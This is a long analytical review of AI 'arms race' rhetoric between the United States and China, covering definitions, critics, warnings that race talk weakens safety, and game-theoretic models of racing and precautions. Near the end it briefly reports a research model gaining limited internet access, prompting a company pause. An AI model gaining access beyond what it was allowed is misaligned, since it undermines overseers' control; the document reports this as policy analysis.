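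*Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) likewise describes arms-race rhetoric about the United States and China as "increasingly prominent" over the previous five years. That may well be right, but it can't be tested against CSET's counts, which stop in 2020.

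## Whether "arms race" was an accurate description

The United States and China were not in an AI arms race between 2017 and 2019, at least as scholars of war usually define one. They were military rivals, and each studied what the other was doing with AI. But the American military spent very little on AI, and nobody outside China knew how much the Chinese military spent. Several of the writers who rejected the phrase agreed that the two militaries were competing, and objected mainly to what the phrase leaves out.

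### The definition, condition by condition

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre tested AI against a strict definition of an arms race, using criteria from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Wallace required two countries of roughly comparable strength, with closely interdependent foreign and defence policies, whose military spending grew abnormally fast because of their rivalry. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, which could reach 20 or 25.

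The United States and China were clearly rivals, and Scharre accepts that they arguably met Wallace's conditions on strength and interdependence.

Evidence of a military build-up is much harder to find. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget, but Wallace's test concerns how fast spending grows. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending grew quickly at first, from just over $600 million in 2016 to over $800 million in 2017. A later edition of the same report gives $927 million for 2020, which implies growth of only about 5 percent a year after 2017. (The comparison is rough, because the earlier figures count contracts and the last comes from a budget request.) Wallace also measured whole military budgets, and AI spending was too small to affect those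 much. Doubling the $5 billion would have raised the Pentagon's total spending by less than 1 percent.

Even the Pentagon's head of research, Michael Griffin, who wanted more money for AI, said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it".

Chinese spending is more uncertain. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, estimated for CSET that China's government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, not the tens of billions that some had suggested. To estimate the military part, they presumed that at least some of the science spending the finance ministry had not itemised was military, and assumed that AI's share of it was about the same as in civilian research. They asked readers not to cite such component figures on their own. MIT Technology Review reported from their work that most of China's AI money seemed to go to non-military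 research, while most planned American federal spending on AI was for defence. This is weak evidence about Chinese military spending, because the military share rested on an assumption. According to the South China Morning Post, CSET later examined thousands of Chinese military contracts and found that China's military might be spending as much on AI as America's, or more.

There is better evidence that the American and Chinese militaries were reacting to each other. Barnes and Chin reported in *The New Arms Race in AI* (2018) that around 2014 Pentagon planners reviewed China's military investments with a "palpable sense of alarm" and began looking for technologies that would give the United States a new advantage. Chinese military researchers then closely followed the resulting Third Offset Strategy. But the planners were alarmed by China's growing overall military strength, so the strategy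 was only partly a reaction to Chinese AI.

Armed forces also wanted AI for reasons unrelated to a rival's AI. The Pentagon first used Project Maven against the Islamic State. The political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that wealthy countries with small populations, such as Australia, have trouble recruiting soldiers and would like machines to do some of the work. Wallace excluded spending growth with domestic causes, and much of the military interest in AI probably came from commercial progress that any modern army would want to use.

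Finally, in the classic arms races each side could count something, such as battleships or warheads. The Congressional Research Service expected that most AI purchases would not produce countable objects, because the military would build the software into larger systems. Even the money is hard to count. The Cipher Brief's *Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI* puts the Pentagon's proposed AI investment for 2021 at $2.5 billion, about three times the figure Transformer gives for the same year. The Science & Technology Policy Institute, an American research organisation, looked at some of China's most transparent civilian funding programmes and found $138 million for AI, where CSET's method gave between $211 million and $452 million. There are so many statistics, and so little agreement about which ones matter, that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants", as the think tank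 CEPA puts it.

Some definitions of an arms race have no numerical threshold, so a lack of good data doesn't rule one out. Poor data may also make a competition more dangerous. Horowitz expected countries to assume the worst about their rivals' AI because they can't watch it being built, as they can with an aircraft carrier.

### Four objections to the phrase

Elsa Kania thought "arms race" was too narrow a description. In Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), she wrote that AI was neither a weapon nor a single technology. Armed forces could use it to defend computer networks, analyse video or predict when equipment would need repair. She thought AI's effects outside the military might matter more for security, for example if automation caused enough unemployment to destabilise countries. She also described extensive cooperation between American and Chinese researchers.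 She thought this could benefit both countries, but that some of it deserved scrutiny because of China's policy of military-civil fusion.

Kania thought the military competition was real and hard to control. She doubted that a ban on autonomous weapons would work, since no major military seemed likely to limit itself and compliance would be hard to verify. Instead, she suggested that the United States, China and Russia agree on testing standards and fail-safes. During the Cold War, the United States had developed devices to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons and later openly shared the technology.

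Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding were more concerned that people were overstating China's advantages. *Beyond the AI Arms Race*, their November 2018 review of Kai-Fu Lee's book for *Foreign Affairs*, argued that this encouraged zero-sum thinking. Analysts had cited a $150 billion Chinese semiconductor fund as evidence of China's strength. The fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung had spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone. Kania was one of the analysts who had cited the fund, so even someone who disliked the phrase "arms race" could overestimate China.

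This is a good reason not to treat announced budgets as a build-up. Better evidence of Chinese spending could overcome this objection, but not Kania's point that AI is not a weapon.

*Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (Mecklin, 2019) quotes Heather Roff of the University of Cambridge, who argued that technological competition across whole economies, and in warfare, "is not really an arms race". She thought that describing it in military terms could lead governments to adopt policies that made conflict more likely. Chris Demchak, a scholar of cyberspace who wrote for the same journal issue, agreed that AI had not started a new arms race, but thought the larger danger was that an authoritarian China would come to dominate cyber technology and disrupt the existing global order.

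*Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) responded to Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate who had said in a debate that America was potentially losing the AI arms race to China. Pascal and Hwang asked what the two countries were racing toward, since machine learning is a set of methods for tasks as different as recognising objects and generating symphonies, and it is unclear what it would mean for a country to win. They wanted the United States to stay ahead in military AI, which they expected to bring only incremental improvements for the foreseeable future. But they thought an arms race mentality would make it harder to share data and software for common problems such as disasters and pandemics.

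These objections are not equally strong. The lack of a finish line is a good argument against the word "race", but a weaker one against "arms race", because the battleship race between Britain and Germany had no finish line either. AI's peaceful uses don't rule out an arms race, since nuclear physics has peaceful uses too and there was still a nuclear arms race. There can be an arms race in one use of a general-purpose technology, such as drone swarms, even if most people who work on the technology have no contact with the military.

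Shared research is a better argument against the term "arms race." Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019) noted that the Chinese search company Baidu belonged to an American-based consortium on safe AI, and that Chinese and American researchers shared data and wrote papers together. Soviet and American weapons designers did not work this way during the Cold War. But the argument applies much less to secret military research.

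### The case for taking military competition seriously

Toby Walsh, who led the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that an arms race was "happening amongst militaries around the world already". He was worried about "stupid AI", meaning weapons that could not tell soldiers from civilians. Comparing AI in general to electricity does not refute his claim, because he was talking about particular weapons. But confirming it would require evidence that countries were building these weapons quickly and in response to each other, and the spending figures are too broad to show that.

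Horowitz agreed with the critics that AI was like electricity or the combustion engine, but he thought such technologies could change the balance of power, depending on how armed forces used them. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but at first it saw carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. If AI is similar, the country that invents the best algorithms may not gain the most military power.

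Horowitz considered two ways that military AI might spread. If it relied on commercial software, other countries could copy it quickly, and the competition would involve many countries, like the one over steel and chemicals in the late 19th century. If it relied on secret military research, for example on programs that coordinate a whole battle, the first country to succeed might keep its advantage longer. He expected security dilemmas either way. Countries would hurry in the first case to keep up, and in the second because they feared that a rival would gain a lead they could not close.

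Horowitz thought the comparison with the space race was imprecise but could still be useful if it prompted the American government to act. He saw a gap between what American leaders said about AI and what they bought. The US Navy, for example, had chosen to fund an unmanned refuelling plane instead of a stealthy armed drone. This gap is more evidence against an arms race in 2018. But in September of that year, in CNAS's *The Algorithms of August*, he predicted that an AI arms race was coming. He expected many races among many countries rather than a single contest between the United States and China.

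In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), Scharre argued that the main danger was that countries would rush to deploy unsafe systems because they believed they were in a race, not that they would fall behind. His 2021 article gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The Osprey is therefore good evidence that armed forces cut corners, but it isn't good evidence that competition with China would make them do so more.

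Scharre denied that there was an AI arms race but accepted one looser use of the term. Biologists say predators and prey are in an arms race when they keep evolving in response to each other. Armies might similarly automate more and more decisions to keep up with each other's speed, until commanders could no longer control the fighting. Both sides would then be less safe without either having gained an advantage.

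### How each view counts one researcher

A woman from Wuhan might earn a computer science doctorate in the United States and stay in the country, as most foreign graduates in her field did, to work at a laboratory in California. She and a former classmate in Beijing might then publish a faster way to recognise objects in video, which hospitals could use to guide surgery and armies could use to find trucks in drone footage.

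Describing AI as an arms race requires deciding which side a researcher is on, even if she was educated in China, works in the United States and publishes openly. She could count as an American gain, because China educated her and then lost her, or as an American loss, because the Chinese military can read her work. American leaders reasoned in both ways during this period, which is why Eric Schmidt and the White House drew opposite conclusions about visas.

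The critics would not need to assign her to a side. Kania would probably say that both countries benefit from her work, but would ask whether her classmate's laboratory has military ties. Pascal and Hwang would point to patients in both countries. Zwetsloot and colleagues would see her as part of America's strength in fundamental research, which people overlook when they exaggerate China's lead. Roff would worry that officials who saw her as a military asset would restrict her work and worsen relations with China.

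Horowitz would be more interested in what the two armies did next than in her. Both can read the paper, so the advantage would go to whichever army reorganised itself to use the method well. Scharre would ask whether either army had tested the software before trusting it to tell a military truck from an ambulance.

It would be easy to say which side a researcher was on if she worked on secret weapons for one government. But companies did most AI development in this period, so the hypothetical researcher in California is more typical.

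### Which race it was, then and in 2026

Of the four meanings of "AI race", national economic competition fitted 2017–2019 best. China's plan was mostly industrial policy, and other governments also published strategies to build up their AI industries. Commercial rivalry was just as real, but it was not new and doesn't explain why governments became so interested. Military competition was at an early stage, and "security dilemma" describes it better than "arms race". The idea that governments were racing to AGI had the least support. A few companies were trying to build AGI, but there is no good public evidence that any government had a large programme to do so.

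By 2026, "arms race" was more accurate in its military and AGI senses than it had been. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, said the Trump administration's July 2025 action plan treated AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". Pete Hegseth ordered the American military to put AI into a variety of systems and said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment" (Lawfare). This is close to what Scharre had feared. Governments could also count the advanced chips that companies need to train leading models.

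People still disagree about the phrase. The economist Kenneth Rogoff writes that the two countries are "locked in an arms race" (*Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments*). *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School, University of Cambridge, 2026) argues that the metaphor obscures AI's value as a source of economic growth. In his October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget, which is far too little for an arms race by Wallace's standard. But that figure probably understates the military competition, because the Pentagon now uses models that companies developed largely with their own money.

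## Warnings that race talk itself raises risk

Talk of an AI race has probably made governments somewhat less careful with AI, mainly by giving opponents of safety rules a convenient argument. The size of this effect is unknown because the real rivalry grew at the same time as the talk, and no study appears to separate their effects. University of Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the best-known early warning in November 2017, a month before the White House declared that great-power competition had returned. They argued that describing AI as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing.

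### Talk, racing and winning

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish between talk of a race, an actual race, and someone winning it.

A politician can announce a race that doesn't exist, for example to get a bigger budget. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this could harm public debate. Working out how AI can benefit most people takes long discussions among many groups, and people have less patience for them if they believe a rival's victory would be disastrous. An official who asks for six more months of testing then seems willing to let the rival win.

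Talk could also start the race it describes. With two countries, the steps would be roughly these:

1. American officials say that their country must win at AI.
2. Officials in Beijing conclude that the United States wants to dominate China, and expect hostility.
3. As a precaution, they spend more and share less.
4. Americans notice the spending and the secrecy, and take them as proof that there was a race all along.

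This sequence can happen without anyone lying or wanting a conflict. The American AI reports of 2016 and China's 2017 plan may have set off a similar one. The American reports said little about a race, so governments can alarm each other this way without using the word.

If companies or governments really are racing, each has a reason to skip safety work that would slow it down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already formally modeled this incentive. A real race could also lead to war, because a government that believes its rival is close to a decisive strategic advantage may think sabotage or even an attack is justified while there is still time.

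*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives some reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack the other to stop it from building superintelligence. Both countries have nuclear weapons, an attack might not destroy the other side's AI programme, and policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Officials who don't believe in superintelligence won't risk a war to prevent it, so persuading them that it is near, and that the first country to build it will dominate the rest, removes one of their reasons for restraint. The same belief could also make them take safety more seriously, and Rendall and colleagues count complacency about uncontrolled AI as a danger too.

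Finally, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that whoever won the race would hold far too much power. A country that seems trustworthy when it builds a system may have different leaders when it uses it. People who talk about a race usually overlook this danger because they assume that a victory by their own side would solve the problem.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the best paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society in February 2018. It is a five-page argument with no measurements. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh concede in their abstract that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy". Companies were already competing for a small number of researchers, and China had announced its goals. If the talk partly described what was already happening, it can't be responsible for everything that followed.

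### What to say instead

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested presenting AI instead as a shared project for the global good, or as a tool for problems that countries have in common, such as climate change. They also suggested arguing that careful development is in the field's own interest, since a serious accident or a reputation for weapons work could turn the public against it. This last argument seems the most useful for persuading self-interested governments and companies, because it doesn't require them to care about anyone else.

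They wanted AI researchers to help change the conversation. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed an agenda of watching the rhetoric, cooperating across borders, working out how much research to share, and studying precedents. He also proposed designing a joint project to develop AGI and an agreement to distribute its benefits worldwide. One of his discussion questions was "How do we talk about an AGI race?"

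People who warn about race talk also repeat it, as the signatories of the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons did.

Chatham House (2023), a London think tank, instead suggested ranking countries by how open their institutions are, the rule of law, economic equality and the quality of education outside science and engineering. This might lead to better policy, but it still ranks countries, and a government that cares about power will keep using the old ranking.

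### Two versions from 2019

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Tübingen reviewed 21 sets of ethics guidelines and asked whether they affected what developers did. In a short passage on the AI race, he made a broader claim than Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", made safety precautions, cooperation and dialogue less likely. He reasoned that people who divide the world into their own group and outsiders tend to devalue the outsiders and treat competitors as threats.

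Hagendorff gave evidence that people generally treat outsiders badly, but none that talk of an AI race had changed any laboratory's behaviour. His paper also describes an experiment that makes his warning about race talk look harder to defend. In it, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to eleven ethical dilemmas, and those who had seen a professional code of ethics answered no differently from those who hadn't. If a written code has so little effect on engineers, it isn't obvious why the race metaphor would have a large effect.

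Hagendorff thinks that ethics codes fail largely because they conflict with the commercial pressure to move fast. Race talk also encourages speed, so it could influence behavior even where ethics codes fail. But if so, it mostly gives people permission to do what they already wanted to do, and its independent effect would be small.

In December 2019, Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania took a more practical approach in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a policy brief for CSET. They accepted that the United States would keep competing with China and Russia, and used lessons from earlier dealings between rivals to look at how it could still engage with them on AI safety. Their approach can work even if nobody changes how they talk, because two armies can agree on how to handle an accident while each calls the other its main competitor.

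### China as a reason not to regulate

The part of the warning most clearly borne out is that caution would come to look like defeat. By 2025, a standard argument against regulating AI in the United States was that regulation would mean losing the race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Companies had cited China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, but the later campaigns were larger and targeted particular laws.

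In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website with funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main complaint was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53.

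In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1.

Officials and companies also used the argument to defend positions they held for other reasons. David Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1 model to defend President Trump's revocation of President Biden's executive order on AI, but Trump had promised to revoke it months earlier. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's AI plan and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data, which OpenAI would have wanted even if China had no AI industry.

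These cases show that the argument was common, but they are poor evidence that it determined any decision. Two later statements are better evidence because the speakers gave the race as their reason. In an extract that the International Center for Law and Economics published, Pete Hegseth said that military AI "is going to be a race" and "therefore speed wins". The second statement came after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026)). He also said that "negative forces" were bringing up things that wouldn't happen.

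Trump's refusal closely fits the warning. He treated caution as a way to lose, even though the people asking for it ran the companies that were supposed to be winning. But the race may not have been his real reason. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies also dismissed the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving, and someone who believes that can justify doing nothing without appealing to a race.

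Three months earlier, in June 2026, Trump's administration had also moved towards oversight, even though it constantly talked about winning. Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

There is less evidence about how race talk affected China. Samm Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its action plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That reaction fits Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, but it is a single remark, and it became public through an American critic of the race story.

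### The claim that the race was a fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the story of a US-China race to a decisive strategic advantage was largely untrue but could become self-fulfilling. Transformer's article, which draws on a later paper he co-wrote, gives much of the evidence. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.

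Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, want to build AGI, but they have had much less money. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, so their conclusion is not fully independent support. But after nine years of American attention, nobody has produced good public evidence of a large Chinese state programme to build AGI, which gives the conclusion some further support.

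"Fiction" is a fair word for the claim that Beijing was racing to AGI, but it is much too strong for the rivalry as a whole. China wanted to lead the world in AI, and its armed forces wanted to use the technology.

The race narrative has come closer to being self-fulfilling in the United States than in China. In 2024, seven years after Altman's reported claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the United States create "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Chinese officials could reasonably have concluded from this recommendation that China needed one too.

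The chip export controls of October 2022 are another possible case. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo describes how American officials first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, then came to focus on China, which might reach AGI first. The controls gave Beijing a practical reason to expect hostility and to build its own chip industry. They are the most consequential policy that belief in a race plausibly helped cause. But China had already been trying for years to reduce its dependence on foreign chips, and American officials had ordinary military reasons to restrict chip exports.

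### Competition that came before the talk

Much of the competition began before the talk that supposedly caused it. Google and Meta were trying to buy DeepMind by 2014, and in 2015 the Pentagon was planning to use AI to counter Chinese and Russian military advances. CSET's counts of news articles also fit the warning poorly, because the share of AI articles that used competitive language peaked in 2015, while spending on AI kept rising for another decade.

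Technical progress probably explains much of both the race talk and the competition itself. As machine learning improved, it became worth competing over, and people noticed the competition and talked about it. ChatGPT's success in November 2022 very likely did more to make other companies hurry than any speech about China. Race talk may still have made things worse, but when technical progress drives both, it is easy to mistake one for the cause of the other.

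Critics have continued to argue that the race framing is self-fulfilling. Contributors to a Cambridge anthology made the argument again in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Testing the claim would require more than repetition. Evidence could include internal records showing that a company or ministry dropped a safeguard because of a rival, or an experiment in which officials planned the same AI programme with and without race language.

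### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Some people who accept the idea of a race think that winning it is the safe option. A careful developer with a six-month lead can spend three months on testing and still be first, which it couldn't do if it were level with a reckless rival. A Lawfare article that is otherwise hostile to the race frame grants that American superiority in AI can be beneficial "on the margin". In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues for speed for a different reason, that reaching AGI sooner could make relations between the great powers more stable.

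The argument for a lead assumes that the lead will last and that the leader will be willing to give it up for safety. Abiri doubts that leads last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. By December 2026 American companies were still some months ahead, enough for a short pause. But Trump gave the American lead as a reason not to slow down, and a government that thinks this way will never find the right time to give up its lead for safety.

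Companies have behaved differently. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because a research model had gained limited internet access, the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to.

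These pauses refute the strongest version of the warning, that nobody who believes in a race can slow down. Amodei believes there is a race. He has pressed for years for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and has written that democracies should develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Both companies also compete directly with each other and with Google, so by pausing they risked losing ground to more immediate rivals than China.

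The pauses were short, though. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The companies would quite possibly have stopped for longer without competitive pressure, but that pressure came at least as much from other American companies as from talk about China.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Race talk does not reliably prevent cooperation. Ten days before his summit with Xi Jinping, Trump was telling reporters that whoever wins AI wins, yet in the autumn of 2026 the two leaders reached an agreement on the misuse of AI and planned a formal dialogue.

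Fear of a race can even encourage talks. A Hoover Institution working paper describes how the United States, some years after the Cuban Missile Crisis brought it close to nuclear war, sought agreements with the Soviet Union to limit both sides' arsenals. The two governments still regarded each other as enemies, but they had come to see the contest itself as a danger to both. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted people to see an AI race the same way.

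It isn't clear that Trump sees AI this way. During the summit week he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position with Xi's. By 2 October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, and instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026).

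## A formal model of racing and safety

In the model behind many of the warnings about race rhetoric, teams that fear a rival's success take fewer precautions than otherwise identical teams that don't. Rhetoric could therefore raise risk by increasing that fear, but the model cannot show how much it changes teams' feelings about their rivals. Armstrong and colleagues circulated the model in 2013 and published it in 2016. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they thanked for discussing it with them, later co-wrote the best-known warning about race rhetoric. Some newer models leave more room for cooperation, and some reverse the original's most surprising result, that a race is more dangerous when teams know more about their rivals.

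### The model

Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team then receives one of three payoffs:

- 1 if it wins and its system is safe
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's system is safe
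- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

### Two teams that know each other's capabilities

Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by D, and both know it. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D. It has two options:

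- **Stay behind.** The leader wins, and the follower can expect (1 − e)s.
- **Undercut.** The follower wins with safety just below s − D, and can expect almost s − D.

The follower gains by undercutting if s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore hold its safety at D/e, or at 1 if D/e is larger than 1. If it took more precautions, the follower would overtake it. It has no reason to take fewer, because it is already winning.

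Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, recovered it as a special case of a more general model, in which the follower's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. For a lead of 0.3, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 70% |
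| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0% |

The leader wins in every row, so the follower's threat to overtake affects only how safe the winning system is. This can hurt both teams. At an enmity of 0.5, the follower's expected payoff is 0.3. If it could bind itself not to overtake, the leader would take full precautions and the follower would get 0.5. But a promise alone isn't credible, because once the leader had slowed down, the follower could overtake it and expect almost 0.7.

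### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Because safety runs only from 0 to 1, a high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks. The base case has two teams, enmity 1 and μ = 1, and each later column changes one of these values.

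| What teams know | Base case | Five teams | Enmity 0.5 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more risk. When capabilities are public, this is because the best two teams tend to be closer in capability. The average gap between them shrinks from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams can then reduce the risk, because weak teams are the ones that cut corners and, with more teams, a weak one is less likely to win.

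In the table, teams that know nothing about capabilities are never in more danger than teams that know something. A team that doesn't know its position has little reason to take risks, while two teams that know they are close have a strong reason to. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on enmity and μ.

This result depends partly on the assumption that the team with even the smallest lead always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that a team slightly behind can still finish first. They found that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when small leads are decisive. Otherwise, public knowledge reduces risk, because a team that learns it is far behind has less reason to cut corners.

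### How race talk could change the numbers

The model doesn't include rhetoric, but rhetoric could affect two of its quantities. The first is enmity, e. If officials with a lead of 0.3 come to believe that a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, and their rivals come to believe the same, e might rise from 0.3 to 1 and the risk from zero to 70 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that e can be high because the rivals are already hostile or because the technology would give the winner a large advantage over the loser. They quote Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world, which would raise e for the second reason, even between countries that get along.

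Warnings about disaster have the opposite effect and lower enmity, e. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give disaster its own cost, C, measured against a safe win worth 1, and use W for the winner's advantage over the loser when there is no disaster. They present this as a departure from the 2013 model, but their payoffs can be rescaled to match the original ones, with e equal to W/(1 + C). If the winner takes everything (W = 1), enmity is 1 when disaster means only losing the prize (C = 0), and 0.5 when it also brings a further loss equal to the prize (C = 1). A government can therefore become more careful without liking its rival any better. A speech that calls AI both the key to world power and a danger to everyone could raise or lower e, depending on which claim its listeners believe.

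The second quantity is what the leader believes about D. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, but alarming reports convince it that the lead is only 0.1. It will then choose safety of 0.2, not 0.6, and the risk will be 80 percent instead of 40. (This goes slightly beyond the original model, in which teams may be ignorant but not mistaken.)

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a real case of such a mistake. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States built its own missiles quickly, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviets had 4.

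### Whether rivals have to race

The teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues knew this was a simplification and suggested that real teams could build trust, merge or agree on common aims. In 2018 OpenAI made a promise of this kind, to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out when such promises are likely to hold. All three were at OpenAI. In their simplest case, two companies each decide whether to develop AI responsibly. A company's payoff is A if both do, B if only it does, C if only the other does, and D if neither does. (These letters are unrelated to the earlier ones.) If it thinks the other will be responsible with probability p, it should be responsible too when

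pA + (1 − p)B > pC + (1 − p)D.

Companies are therefore more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more (a higher p), gain more from joint restraint, lose less from being the only careful company, gain less from exploiting a careful one, and fare worse when everyone is careless. Askell and colleagues classify enmity under the third factor, because it makes losing to a careless rival worse.

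The formula also implies that kinder language can't always prevent carelessness. If C is greater than A and D is greater than B, a company does better by being careless whatever its rival does. Trust won't change its choice, so someone has to change the payoffs. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but Askell and colleagues think that regulation, liability and customers have made selling unsafe drugs expensive enough to stop a race to the bottom. They also note that companies that interact repeatedly can reward and punish each other, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round.

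Askell and colleagues also questioned the idea of a race. Later entrants to a market often do better than the first, because they can learn from its mistakes, and AI development may have no finish line. If being first is worth little, companies have little reason to neglect safety. Askell and colleagues warned that unnecessarily adversarial rhetoric could become self-fulfilling, but they did not test this.

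Roussel and colleagues applied similar reasoning to two countries that must either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part, their formulas give these results:

- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each prefers to pause if the other does, and to race if the other races.
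- Above that, each pauses whatever the other does.

Talk probably matters most in the middle range, where a country that expects its rival to race will race too. Nobody knows which range the United States and China are in. Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control of AI is rising, but they rely mainly on American opinion polls, open letters and Western policy up to 2025, which are weak evidence of what either government believes now.

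Not everyone agrees that the prospect of a worse catastrophe would restrain the racers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the harm from a shared disaster cancels out of each side's decision about when to move. The disagreement seems to depend on whether one side's restraint lowers the total risk. A country that expects its rival to run the same risk anyway gains little safety from its own caution.

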